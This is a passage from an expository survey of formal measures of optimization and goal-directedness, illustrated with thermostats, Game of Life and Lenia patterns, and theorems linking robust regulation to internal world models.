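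Let D_t be the difference between the room's temperature in a nudged run and in the undisturbed one. In the frozen run the cooling is the same as before, so D_t stays at 0.001 forever. In the live run, subtracting the equations for the two runs gives

D_t = D_(t−1) − k·D_(t−2).

The desired temperature has cancelled out. If the difference shrinks by a constant factor λ per step, then λ² = λ − k, and the larger solution is

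λ = (1 + √(1 − 4k))/2.

For k = 0.01, λ is about 0.9899, and roughly 1/25,000 of the nudge is left after 1,000 steps. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the live difference to the frozen difference is then about −10.1. Doubling k to 0.02 lowers λ to about 0.9796 and changes the log ratio to about −20.6, slightly more than double the magnitude. The size of the nudge cancels out of the ratio.

The frozen run also separates the effect of feedback from the effect of a leak. Suppose a leak removes 5 per cent of the error at each step, and a thermostat removes another 10 per cent. After ten steps, 20 per cent of the disturbance is left with the thermostat live and 60 per cent with it frozen, so the log ratio is about −1.1. For the timer, the live and frozen runs are identical, so the log ratio is 0. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* made much the same comparison by having robots replay their actions from an undisturbed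 run, but it counted successes instead of measuring how much of the disturbance was left.

Bostock found that the score stayed the same even when the room's temperature swung in a huge wave. He thought this was almost certainly because the model thermostat is so mathematically pure. The equations support this explanation, since the wave adds the same amount to every run and cancels when one run is subtracted from another. The score measures how fast the effect of a perturbation fades, not whether the system reaches a target, so a thermostat could score well while the wave kept its room far from the desired temperature.

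A high score isn't evidence of a goal in any richer sense either. Suppose a marble is creeping down a bowl of honey, and the analyst treats the bowl as the optimizer and freezes the force it exerts. The nudge then persists in the frozen run and fades in the live one, as it does with the thermostat. The idealized thermostat without a delay even gets an infinite score when k = 1, because it removes the whole nudge in one step and the ratio is zero.

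### What the optimizer erases and amplifies

One can repeat the comparison for anything in the past that might affect the outcome. *Differential Optimization Reframes and Generalizes Utility-Maximization* (2023), Bostock's follow-up, classifies an influence as erased if it affects the outcome less with the optimizer live than with it frozen, and as amplified if it affects the outcome more. Bostock calls the fully erased influences the optimizer's victims and the amplified ones "utility-function-like".

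A thermostat erases differences in the room's starting temperature and amplifies changes to the dial setting. Turning the dial changes the room's final temperature when the thermostat is running, but has no effect when its output is frozen. Separating erased changes from amplified ones therefore recovers some of the information about the target that the score for a single nudge leaves out. But the thermostat also amplifies thermometer errors, so this separation does not distinguish a system's target from its beliefs.

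A commenter raised a related objection about soccer. Both teams respond to the position of the ball, but they want different things done with it, so knowing what affects their behaviour doesn't reveal their aims. Bostock replied that the players erase the ball's position, since they force the ball towards the goal from wherever it is, and amplify the position of the opponents' goal. This only partly answers the objection, because each team also reacts to the position of the goal it defends, so both goals are probably amplified for both teams. An observer would still need to see which way each team sends the ball.

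The measure assumes that someone has drawn a boundary around the optimizer. To find this boundary, Bostock suggests starting with a large region, moving pieces out of it one at a time, and keeping those whose removal greatly shrinks the set of amplified influences, though he admits this may not always work. He also conjectures that a powerful optimizer will erase many influences, and that an AI system can be aligned only if its creators are among the influences it amplifies.

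The split gives a useful answer for the simulated mouse without anyone having to guess how the mouse ranks outcomes. If the mouse heads for the corner, its final position does not depend on where it started or where the cheese is, but changes when the corner moves. The corner's influence runs through the network, because moving the corner would have no such effect if the mouse merely replayed its old moves. The experimenter still has to think of moving the cheese and the corner separately.

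### The smallest disturbance that defeats the system

Ecologists and applied mathematicians measure a system's robustness by how hard it must be pushed before it fails to return. *Resilience of dynamical systems* (2021) traces the use of one such measure, the width of the basin of attraction (the set of states from which the system returns), back to the ecologist C. S. Holling. To find the smallest critical shock, Morr and colleagues consider only the states that the assumed disturbances could produce. If all of those states lie inside the basin, the smallest critical shock is infinite.

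By this measure the idealized thermostat is infinitely robust, however weak it is, because it recovers from any single loss of heat. *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (2017) avoids this problem by using the smallest disturbance from which the system does not return within a set time. Suppose the system must get within half a degree of the target in 20 steps. With k = 0.1, the thermostat fails after a loss of more than 0.5/0.9^20, or about 4.1 degrees. With k = 0.2, it recovers from losses of up to about 43 degrees. The timer fails after any loss of more than half a degree, however long the time limit is.

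A deadline that is too early can also lead an observer to conclude that a stable system has failed, because some stable systems, as Morr and colleagues point out, move farther from their attractor before they come back.

A worst-case measure can also depend on a single isolated state. In the square-root program with a step size of 0.05, the nearest state to √2 from which the estimate reaches neither root is √7, at a distance of 1.23. A random disturbance would almost never land exactly on that isolated point. Ignoring such points, the estimate can move 2.05, as far as √12, before the program fails. Basin stability gives isolated points no weight because it measures a probability.

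The hardest choice is how to compare disturbances of different kinds, such as a one-degree drop in temperature and a millimetre of damage to a sensor, which have no obvious common scale. Morr and colleagues use straight-line distance, but note that systems with different kinds of variables may need a weighted version.

### The formulas applied to one room

The thermostat and the timer can serve as a common test of the formulas. The idealized room has no leaks and starts 10 degrees too cold, with k = 0.1 and a deadline of step 20. Outcomes are ranked by how close the room is to the desired temperature, and the default distribution is uniform over errors from 0 to 10 degrees. The shove at step 10 cools the room by 4 degrees, and a room counts as on target if it is within 3 degrees of the desired temperature.

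| Formula | Thermostat | Timer | What the analyst must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's bits, undisturbed run | 3.0 | 3.0 | A ranking and a default distribution |
| Yudkowsky's bits, shoved run | 1.9 | 0.9 | The same, and a shove |
| Altair's relative bits from starts 10, 5 and 2 degrees too cold | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0, 0.4, −1.8 | A ranking, a default distribution, a set of starts and a deadline |
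| Bostock's log ratio, ten steps after a nudge | −1.05 | 0 | A boundary, something to nudge, something to watch and a deadline |
| Smallest loss of heat at step 10 that leaves the room off target | 5.1 degrees | 1.8 degrees | A target, a deadline and a way to measure disturbances |

Every row except the first distinguishes the timer from the thermostat. In the third row, the timer leaves a room that starts 2 degrees too cold further from its target temperature, because it adds almost 9 degrees of heat whatever the starting temperature. The thermostat gains the same 3.0 bits from every start, so its counterfactual optimization over those starts is zero, even though it is the more robust device.

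Bostock's formula is the only one in the table that does not need a ranking or a target, which makes it attractive for a network whose goal is unknown. It is less novel than it looks, because in a room without leaks the size of its log ratio equals the number of steps since the nudge divided by the characteristic return time. Morr and colleagues list this return time among the established measures, and it is the time a small deviation takes to shrink to about 37 per cent of its size.

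They class it as a local measure, meaning it describes the response to very small disturbances, whereas the smallest critical shock is nonlocal. The two measures can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose one thermostat has k = 0.2 but a safety cut-out that shuts it down for good if the room is more than 5 degrees off target. Another has k = 0.1 and no cut-out. Ten steps after a small nudge, their log ratios are −2.2 and −1.05, so the thermostat with the cut-out seems about twice as strong. But if both rooms start at the desired temperature, a loss of just over 5 degrees shuts that thermostat down, while the one without a cut-out can lose 8.6 degrees and still be within 3 degrees of its target ten steps later. A small nudge never triggers the cut-out, so the cut-out doesn't affect any local measure.

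## Tests of the definition in simulated worlds

A simulated world with simple rules is a good place to test definitions of this kind. Its whole state is a list of numbers that includes everything that affects its future. An experimenter can restore any state exactly, change one number and run the world again. The same rules apply everywhere and none is specific to agents, so the analyst has to draw any boundary between an agent and its surroundings.

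The best-known such world is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised and *Scientific American* published in 1970. It is an infinite grid of square cells, each live or dead, with eight neighbours. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live. All other cells die or stay dead. Researchers often use a small board on which each edge joins the opposite one. A 6-by-6 board has 2^36 possible states, or about 69 billion.

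A block is a 2-by-2 square of live cells, which never changes if left alone. A glider is a group of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. An eater is a seven-cell pattern that destroys a glider arriving along the right line. The collision briefly deforms the eater, which then regains its shape.

### Patterns, contexts and masks

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar (2021) precisely defined two of Flint's measures, robustness and retargetability, for this world. They wanted a setting with no built-in boundary around the agent because they doubt that people will be able to enforce one around highly capable AI systems.

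A pattern is any assignment of live and dead to all the cells of the grid. The agent p is a pattern with finitely many live cells, and its surroundings, called the context c, are a pattern too. A mask marks the cells that the agent takes over. By default, these are its live cells and every cell that touches one, so a block's mask is a 4-by-4 square. To instantiate p in c is to build a board c(p) that

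matches p in every cell the mask covers, and matches c in every other cell.

This operation gives meaning to the question of what the same agent would do elsewhere, which is otherwise unclear in a world with only one history. A property P is a set of boards, and it serves as the target set. A run achieves P if it is in P at some step. The remaining definitions follow from these:

- p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, the run that starts from c(p) achieves P.
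- The basin of attraction of p for P is the largest set of contexts within which p is robust for P.
- The minimal property of p within C is the smallest P for which p is robust within C.
- p is retargetable for a set of properties if there is a single set of contexts C such that, for each property in the set, some small change to p produces a pattern that is robust for that property within C.

Suppose the agent is an eater and each board in C contains only one glider, on course to be eaten. Every run then ends with the eater alone, so its minimal property contains a single board. If the agent is instead a block and C consists of unchanging patterns too far away to interact with it, nothing changes in any run. Each context then gives a different final board, so the minimal property has as many members as C. Krakovna and Kumar therefore compare the eater to Flint's ball in a valley and the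 block to Filan's bottle cap. They compare the glider to a satellite, because a collision can redirect it and it does not return to its old course.

A minimal property resembles a goal inferred from behaviour, and both depend on C in the same way. If the cheese is in the corner in every context, the simulated mouse is robust both for reaching the cheese and for reaching the corner.

Achieving a property is a weak requirement, because a ball that rolls through the bottom of a valley and out the other side still achieves "at the bottom". Krakovna and Kumar also define a stronger version, in which the run must stay in P from some step onwards. The two versions agree for any property that a run cannot leave once it enters.

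Every disturbance in these definitions is present at the start, though some take effect later. For example, a context may contain a glider that will hit the agent after a thousand steps. Krakovna and Kumar accept that this probably does not cover every change an outsider could make mid-run. One reason is that Life has "Garden of Eden" patterns, which no earlier board can produce, as LifeWiki's *Problem*, a list of solved and open problems about the game, explains. An outsider could put one on the board at step 1,000, but no starting context could produce it then. The mask also sets every cell of the agent at the start, so the agent always begins intact, and only something in the context can damage it later.

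One example of retargetability is a glider gun, a pattern that keeps emitting gliders. Rotating it makes it fire into a different quarter of the grid. The rotation is a small change by the length of its description, but a large one by the number of cells that differ. The other example is a Turing machine, a general-purpose computer built out of Life cells, which produces a different output when its input changes. By that standard, a pocket calculator is highly retargetable, because pressing different keys gives a different answer. The contexts in this example contain only unchanging patterns that do not overlap the machine, so it doesn't demand much robustness either.

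Krakovna and Kumar suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict. If a small change can redirect a pattern, that change might also happen by accident in some contexts. A thermostat has the same weakness, since a passer-by can knock the dial that its owner uses to set the temperature.

### The empty board

Krakovna and Kumar at first counted the empty board as an optimizing system. Its target set contains only the empty board, and its basin contains every board whose live cells are too few and too scattered to survive. For example, a lone live cell has no live neighbours, so it dies at the next step. But a lone live cell added far from a block also dies, leaving only the block. The same is true of any finite pattern, so by this test every finite pattern is an optimizing system. Krakovna and Kumar found that result uninteresting and withdrew the example.

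The stray cell is like a dummy dial that springs back to 0 regardless of the stone on the shelf. A commenter on the article was willing to accept the result and suggested treating parts of the world that cannot affect each other as separate optimizing systems. The stray cell's death then doesn't count as optimization by the block, while the eater still counts as optimizing because it affects the glider. This rules out the block, but the empty board still qualifies.

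Excluding the empty board would require a way to compare target sets by size, but Krakovna and Kumar left size undefined because they found no clearly correct measure. Counting boards does not work on an endless grid. There are infinitely many positions for an approaching glider and just as many for a stray cell, and in both cases the run ends in a single board, so counting cannot rank the eater above the block. Krakovna and Kumar also considered the number of live cells, the smallest rectangle enclosing them and the length of the shortest program describing the set. By any of these measures, the empty board is about the smallest possible target.

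### Flipping one cell

The smallest disturbance in Life is to flip a single cell from live to dead or dead to live. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas (2025), in *Conway's game "Life" perturbed*, flipped cells one at a time in and around the most common patterns and recorded what was left once the board settled. For a block, 28 flips change the outcome permanently. Working through the rules by hand shows which cells these are.

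| Cell flipped | Number of such cells | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| One of the block's own cells | 4 | The block, restored at the next step |
| A cell touching a corner of the block | 4 | A five-cell pattern called a boat |
| A cell touching a side of the block | 8 | Nothing |
| A cell directly facing the block across a one-cell gap | 8 | A six-cell pattern called a beehive |
| A cell across the same gap but one place to the side | 8 | Nothing |
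| Any other cell | The rest of the board | The block |

The block therefore survives 8 of the 36 possible flips on a 6-by-6 board, 72 of 100 on a 10-by-10 board, and 999,972 of a million on a board with a thousand cells to a side. If robustness is measured by the share of flips survived, adding empty space can make the block look arbitrarily robust. The number of harmful flips avoids this problem because it is 28 on all three boards. For a glider, the number is 32, averaged over the shapes it passes through as it moves.

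The empty board survives any single flip, and it is the only pattern known to do so. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas looked for others on boards from 5-by-5 to 10-by-10. Starting from a block, they tried every flip, let the board settle, and repeated this with each new pattern that appeared. They reached 9 patterns on the smallest board and 513,875 on the largest, and none survived every flip. If flips continue, with enough time between them for the board to settle, all these patterns eventually turn into the empty board. The empty board, which Krakovna and Kumar withdrew as an example, therefore does best under repeated disturbance.

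No one yet knows whether an unbreakable pattern exists on the endless grid. In September 2026, LifeWiki also listed two related problems as open. The first, which Conway posed in 1972, is whether a finite pattern can protect its central cell from ever changing, whatever lies outside the pattern. The second is whether any pattern can absorb a single glider from any direction and continue unaffected. One reader of Krakovna and Kumar's article suggested building a wall that collapses in the same way wherever a glider hits it, so that the collapse triggers machinery that rebuilds the wall. Such a pattern would in effect detect damage and respond to it. Krakovna and Kumar ask whether, for some sets of contexts, every robust pattern must do something like perceiving.

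Robustness is much easier to achieve under other rules. *Cellular automaton model of self-healing* (2024) describes a rule under which an endless checkerboard of ones and zeros repairs itself after any finite number of ones are changed to zeros. Each step repairs at least one damaged cell, so damage to 50 cells lasts at most 50 steps. The checkerboard also recovers if a finite number of zeros are changed to ones. It has a single target and an enormous basin, but nothing it does calls for describing it as an agent.

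### Using flips to locate an optimizer

Altair, who adapted Yudkowsky's measure of optimization in bits to trajectories, proposed locating the optimizer in a world by flipping one cell at a time. His example is a glider gun on an otherwise empty board, with boards ranked by how many gliders they contain. The experimenter flips a cell, runs the board for 1,000 steps, counts the gliders, then restores the board and repeats this for the next cell. A cell counts as part of the optimizer if flipping it greatly reduces the number of gliders. Altair expected most flips either to make no difference or to wreck the gun almost completely.

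Altair recognized that the test could count something the optimizer needs to succeed as part of the optimizer. For example, a change in empty space might create a moving pattern that hits the gun. The gun needs that space to stay empty, but the space is not part of the gun. He hoped that changing only one cell at a time would prevent most such cases.

The block suggests that it would not. If we rank boards by whether they contain a block, the test picks out 28 empty cells outside the block. It misses the block's own four cells, because the block regrows any one of them. The test can therefore miss parts that a system can replace and include empty space that the system only depends on. Altair accepted that some optimization has no particular location. For instance, life on Earth would eventually refill any square mile that someone cleared.

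Altair did not do the glider-gun calculation, and nobody appears to have published one since. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas came closest with their flips, but they did not test a gun. They grouped all patterns that grow without limit together and assumed a flip would never return them to a limited size.

### Creatures in Lenia

Lenia, which Bert Chan introduced in 2019, is a continuous relative of Life. Each cell has a value between 0 and 1. At every step, the cell takes a weighted average U of the values around it, and a fixed growth function G converts this average into a rise or a fall:

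new value = old value + Δt·G(U), cut off at 0 and 1.

Here Δt is the step size. Under some versions of the rule, certain patterns hold together and travel across the grid. Researchers call these patterns creatures.

In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) disturbed four such creatures by hiding parts of the grid. A hidden cell contributes nothing to its neighbours' averages, and the visible cells count for proportionally more. For example, if a hidden region covers a quarter of the weights in a cell's average, the sum over the visible cells is divided by 0.75. They made ten layouts of hidden regions and started each creature at the centre of each layout, facing in each of 360 directions, for a total of 3,600 runs per creature. Each run lasted up to 2,000 steps.

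Cool and colleagues needed a target set to decide whether a creature had recovered. They sorted the cell values on the board from highest to lowest and compared the list with a typical one, based on 5,400 snapshots of the undisturbed creature. They counted a creature as recovered when the average difference over five consecutive steps was within the range seen in the undisturbed creature. This comparison ignores where the cells are, so a scrambled creature could pass in principle, but they report that it reliably distinguished the creatures from blank grids, runaway growth and changed forms.

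Three of the four creatures tended to turn away from hidden regions, although nobody had designed them to. The researchers named this behaviour agnosiophobia, or fear of the unknown. To find out how it worked, they placed a hidden patch of 3 by 3 cells at every point on each creature's body.

| Creature | Among hidden regions | With a small hidden patch on its body |
|---|---|---|
| O2u | Turns away as it approaches; survived longest on average | Dies if the patch is at the centre of its front edge or in parts of its core; nearby patches can turn it almost 180 degrees |
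| K4s | Follows the edge, or changes form and leaves in the opposite direction | Has a few lethal spots, behind those that turn it sharply |
| K6s | Often follows the edge instead of turning away at once | Never dies and turns only slightly, though some patches cause a lasting change of form or runaway growth |
| S1s | Dies on meeting a hidden region; survived for the shortest time on average | Dies if the patch is almost anywhere along its front |

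A patch on the creature's right side turned it left, and one on its left side turned it right. The creature made large turns only when it was badly distorted and slow to recover. The spots where a patch caused large turns were next to the spots where it killed the creature, so Cool and colleagues infer that these disturbances brought the creature close to the edge of its basin. The creature regained its form but not its heading, because its attractor includes the same form facing in any direction. Cool and colleagues call this partial equifinality, after the older term for reaching the same end state from different starting states.

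The creature fails the test if its heading is taken as the target, but often passes if its form is. The avoidance need not be a separate goal, since it can be a side effect of how the creature recovers its form. But recovery alone does not explain why the creature turns away from the hidden region rather than towards it. Cool and colleagues say the direction depends on each creature's dynamics and could have been otherwise. Robustness to small patches does not predict avoidance either. K6s survived every patch but turned only weakly, and the fragile S1s did not avoid hidden regions at all.

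Cool and colleagues suggest that the shape of a basin might be enough to measure goal-directedness. The measure could account for how a system can change while staying in its attractor, how strongly disturbances push it to change in those ways, and how it behaves near the basin's edge. They object to Heylighen's requirement that a goal-directed system be far from equilibrium, because it would exclude Lenia, which has no clear equivalent of energy, no matter how rich its creatures' behaviour. They would instead rank marbles in bowls, Lenia creatures and organisms on one scale by the complexity of their attractors and basins. They give no formula for this scale and leave open whether basin shape alone would be enough to define it.

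Cool and colleagues' objection to the energy requirement is reasonable for simulated systems, but it does not show that a creature's goal is to keep its form. People find Lenia creatures by searching for patterns that persist, so patterns that fall apart easily are unlikely to end up in an experiment. The creatures' avoidance is more surprising because nobody was searching for it. But the evidence comes from four creatures and one kind of disturbance, and the researchers cannot yet predict from a rule whether a creature will turn away.

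Measuring the shape of a whole basin is also impractical, even in a world whose rules are known. In 2014, Randall Beer classified the effects of all 2^24 (about 16.8 million) perturbations in his analysis of a Life glider. But Lenia's states are continuous and involve far too many cells to enumerate perturbations this way, so Cool and colleagues could map only the part of each basin that their hidden patches reached.

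## What theorems infer about the inside of a robust system

Nobody can test a system under every disturbance. A theorem could help by showing that any system that recovers from enough disturbances must have a certain inner structure, such as a model of its surroundings. An investigator could then predict what the system would do in untested conditions.

A system's behaviour is the relation between its inputs and outputs, and its structure is the mechanism that produces those outputs. Different structures can produce the same behaviour. *Behavior versus structure* gives the example of quicksort and bubble sort, which put any list in the same order by different steps. A system that acts like an agent on some inputs may not do so on others, but one with an agent's structure will keep acting like an agent on untested inputs. However, a theorem that makes assumptions just about behaviour can only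 reach conclusions that hold for every mechanism with that behaviour, so any stronger conclusion requires an assumption about the mechanism.

### Requisite variety and the good regulator

The oldest result is Ashby's law of requisite variety, from the 1950s. Suppose a disturbance can take any of D values, a regulator can choose among R responses, and under any one fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then

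number of different outcomes ≥ D/R.

The proof is by counting. A given outcome can occur at most once for each of the R responses, so at most R of the D disturbances can lead to it.

The house loses 1, 2 or 3 kilowatts of heat depending on the weather, and the outcome is the surplus or shortfall of heat. A heater with one setting leaves three different outcomes, and a heater with two settings leaves at least two. A heater needs three settings to produce the same outcome in all weathers. The law limits what a regulator with few responses can achieve, but it implies nothing about how a successful regulator chooses its responses. Its premise fails for a ball in a valley or a leaky room, where differences between disturbances fade without any response.

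In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a paper whose title made a much stronger claim: "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their setting, a system is in one of several states, each with a known probability. The regulator's response depends on the state, possibly with some randomness, and the state and response together determine the outcome. A regulator is good if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, making the outcome as predictable as possible.

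The proof first shows that a good regulator produces only one outcome in each state of the system. Suppose it sometimes produced outcome A and sometimes outcome B in the same state, and A was at least as common overall. Always producing A in that state would make the outcome more predictable. The proof then shows that if several responses would produce the same outcome in a state, the regulator can use just one of them and do equally well. It therefore needs only a rule that assigns one response to each state. Conant and Ashby called a regulator that follows such a rule a model because the rule maps the system's states onto the regulator's.

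The theorem proves less than its title suggests. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that it covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". If the house has a gas heater and an electric one, and a coin toss decides which one supplies the 2 kilowatts, the temperature is steady but the response is not a function of the state. The rule can also be trivial. In a house that loses 2 kilowatts in every weather, a heater stuck at 2 kilowatts is an ideal regulator, and by this definition it is a model of the house. Even a non-trivial rule need not predict anything, since a three-row table is enough for the first house. Low entropy also doesn't mean that the regulator has reached a desirable target, because a room that is always at 50 degrees has a perfectly predictable temperature.

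### A controller that reproduces its disturbance

In 1976, the control theorists B. A. Francis and W. M. Wonham made the idea of a model more specific. According to their internal model principle, a controller that completely cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them.

The thermostat with k = 0.1 shows how this works. A steady draught that takes 0.2 degrees out of the room at every step leaves it permanently 2 degrees too cold. Suppose an engineer adds integral feedback, a stored number z that accumulates past errors and adds to the heating:

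e_(t+1) = e_t − k·e_t − z_t + d

z_(t+1) = z_t + m·e_t

Here e is the error, d is the draught, and m sets how fast the stored number accumulates. The stored number can stay constant only if the error is zero, and the error can stay at zero only if z equals d. With m = 0.0025, the room recovers as follows.

| Steps after adding integral feedback | Error in degrees | Stored number z |
|---|---|---|
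| 0 | 2.00 | 0.000 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.164 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.196 |
| 150 | 0.01 | 0.200 |

The thermostat ends up storing a number equal to the draught, though it has no sensor for draughts. Once the error is gone, both the stored number and the draught stay constant from one step to the next, so they follow the same law. If the draught grows by 0.001 degrees per step, this thermostat settles at an error of 0.4 degrees. It would need a second accumulator to remove that error, so that its stored number could grow on its own as the draught does. To cancel a daily cycle completely, it would need a part that oscillates once a day.

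Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine a more abstract version by Wonham and a co-author, Hepburn. It assumes that

(a) there is an environment that nothing else influences, a plant (the thing to be controlled) and a controller that observes the plant,

(b) from every starting state, the whole system eventually enters a target set and stays there,

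(c) once it is there, the controller's next state no longer depends on the plant, and

(d) each state that the environment can then be in occurs together with exactly one state of the plant and controller.

By (d), the environment's state determines the controller's state, so a table can list the controller's state for each state of the environment. By (c), the controller then runs on its own. Looking up the controller's state and then letting the controller take a step therefore gives the same result as letting the environment take a step and then looking up the controller's state. "Model" here means this match between the two processes.

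Baltieri and colleagues regard the last two assumptions as strong, and find (d) hard to motivate. An ordinary on-off thermostat that keeps a room within a temperature band violates (c), because it has to keep reading the temperature to do so. Without (d), they can still show that the controller has a model, but of the whole system, including the controller itself. The match can also be many-to-one, so a controller with a single state satisfies it trivially. This result therefore doesn't rule out the heater stuck at 2 kilowatts either.

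### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Virgo and colleagues drop these assumptions by changing what it means to have a model. They describe an agent with internal states, a rule that gives an action for each state, and a rule that updates the state when a sensor reading arrives. The environment has states of its own, responds to the action and produces the reading. The observer chooses a good set G, which contains every combination of agent state and environment state that counts as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set R, a collection of combinations that

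- contains at least one member,
- lies entirely within G, and
- is forward-closed, meaning that the system never leaves R once it is in it.

Suppose a thermostat has two states, heating and idle. The room warms by 1 degree per step during heating and cools by 1 degree per step otherwise. The thermostat switches off when the room reaches 21 degrees and on when it falls to 19. The good set contains every combination of thermostat state and room temperature in which the temperature is from 19 to 21.

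| Thermostat's state | Temperatures paired with it in R | Where the next step leads |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | 19, 20 | To 20, still heating, or to 21 and idle |
| Idle | 20, 21 | To 20, still idle, or to 19 and heating |

Each row can be read as a belief. When the thermostat is heating, the observer interprets it as believing that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. After one step of heating, a rational holder of this belief would expect 20 or 21. A reading of 21 then rules out 20, but the thermostat switches to idle, which the observer interprets as believing "20 or 21". This belief is less precise than it could be, but it is still correct, and Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget.

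The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator with sets G and R if and only if an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that update consistently and always imply that its goal is satisfied. The proof matches the conditions one by one. R is forward-closed exactly when the beliefs update consistently, has a member exactly when some state comes with a possible belief, and lies within G exactly when every belief implies that the goal is satisfied.

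The theorem has no exceptions because it allows trivial beliefs. Virgo and colleagues contrast a detective, whose beliefs change in detail with the evidence, with a doorstop, which has only one state and so always has the same "belief", that the world is somewhere in R. They do not yet have a measure of how far a system is from the doorstop, and without one, an investigator learns very little about a system from the fact that it admits this interpretation.

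The definition of a good regulator is also weaker than robustness in Flint's sense, because it requires only one successful starting state. The timer that adds heat on a fixed schedule can meet it. At step 20 of the timer's undisturbed run, the room is 1.2 degrees too cold, and from then on the temperature only gets closer to the target. If the good set contains every error of up to 3 degrees, the clock readings and temperatures from step 20 onwards form a regulating set. An observer can therefore interpret the timer as believing at step 20 that the room is exactly 1.2 degrees too cold. This belief is more precise than any the thermostat has, but it becomes false when someone opens a window, and the timer never corrects it. To distinguish the two devices, the observer would have to include the window in the environment and ask which starting states with an open window belong to R.

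Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer decides where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and which regulating set to use. This is similar to the argument that agency depends on a frame of reference, and they connect their approach with Dennett's intentional stance. The system's dynamics have to support the observer's choices, but different observers can attribute different beliefs to the same system. The theorem takes the good set, which defines the goal, as given.

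In the earlier paper, Baltieri and colleagues use the same kind of interpretation to connect the internal model principle with Bayesian reasoning. They read the table backwards, so that each controller state stands for the set of environment states paired with it. They prove that these sets behave like the beliefs of a Bayesian reasoner who tracks only what is possible, without assigning probabilities. In the integral thermostat, a stored number of 0.2 stands for the belief that the draught is 0.2.

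This reasoning is limited. The controller ignores its observations once it has reached the target, because they would add no information. Its beliefs also never overlap, since each environment state corresponds to exactly one controller state. Even the on-off thermostat exceeds these limits, because its two beliefs overlap at 20 degrees and it needs its sensor to switch at the right time. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the control theorists' notion of a model is a special case of the Bayesian one.

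### Agents that adapt to a changed environment

Neither kind of model has to contain knowledge useful for anything else. Two theorems from machine learning do imply that an agent has such knowledge, but only if it meets much stronger requirements.

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers changes to the rules of the environment. The paper models the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each variable's values given its causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. A shift changes how a variable gets its value, for example by fixing it or adding a constant to it, and may occur with some probability. The agent knows which shift has taken place and must decide well without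 further training. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible decision rule.

If the agent decides optimally under every such shift, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities for all the variables that affect its utility. If its regret never exceeds δ, its decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate model. This model may miss weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions.

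A simple case shows the idea of the proof. An agent earns 1 point for correctly guessing whether a patient has a disease, which occurs with an unknown probability p. An experimenter announces that they will give the disease to a randomly chosen fraction q of the patients and leave the rest alone. The probability of disease is then q + (1 − q)·p, and the best guess changes from "no" to "yes" when this passes one half. If an optimal agent changes its guess at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.2. When p is 0.2, an agent whose regret is at most 0.1 could change its guess anywhere between q = 0.3125 and q = 0.4375, so the estimate of p could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.27.

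The experimenter can infer causal direction in the same way. If fixing another variable moves the switching point for guesses about the disease, that variable affects the disease. If the disease causes the other variable, fixing that variable does not move the switching point.

The theorem excludes some finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average. It also requires the agent to cope with shifts in every relevant variable, including those it cannot observe. A more important restriction for the study of goal-directedness is that the agent's decision must not influence the part of the environment that determines the utility. The theorem therefore covers diagnosis and prediction, but not thermostats or robots that move things. Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to such cases, but in its current form "robust" means choosing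 well after a change, not returning a disturbed system to a target.

### Recovering a model from an agent with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about agents that do act on their environment. The environment has finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent observes the full state and takes a goal as input. A simple goal is to be in certain states, or to take certain actions in them, now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals combine simple ones in sequence or as alternatives, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

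The agent does not have to be perfect. It has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. From the policy of such an agent, one can then estimate the probability P that an action in one state leads to some other state, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof consists of an algorithm that makes the agent choose between two bets. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with unknown probability P. The algorithm gives the agent the goal of pressing the button ten times and having the door open either at most r times or more than r times. The agent's first action shows which alternative it has chosen. If P is 0.7, the chance of at most six openings is 35 per cent and the chance of at most seven is 62 per cent. The best agent therefore chooses "more than r" when r is 6 and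 "at most r" when r is 7. It would switch at the same point for any P between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more presses would narrow that range.

This is why depth matters. For a transition with P = 0.5, the formula gives the following limits on the error.

| Goal depth n | Failure rate 10 per cent | Failure rate 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

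An agent that does only a tenth as well as possible must still encode an accurate model if its goals are long enough. But that model may contain almost no information about rare events. For an event with probability P = 0.01, a goal depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the limit on the error is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself.

At depth 1 the formula gives no limit. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an optimal agent whose goals concern only the next state need not have a world model, because its policy is compatible with any value of a transition probability. A system of the kind Flint defines, which heads for one target set from every starting point, achieves a single goal, "eventually be in the target set". That goal has depth 1, so the theorem does not apply to the system, however robust it is. The range and length of the goals an agent can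 achieve on request force it to encode a model, and this ability is closer to retargetability than to robustness.

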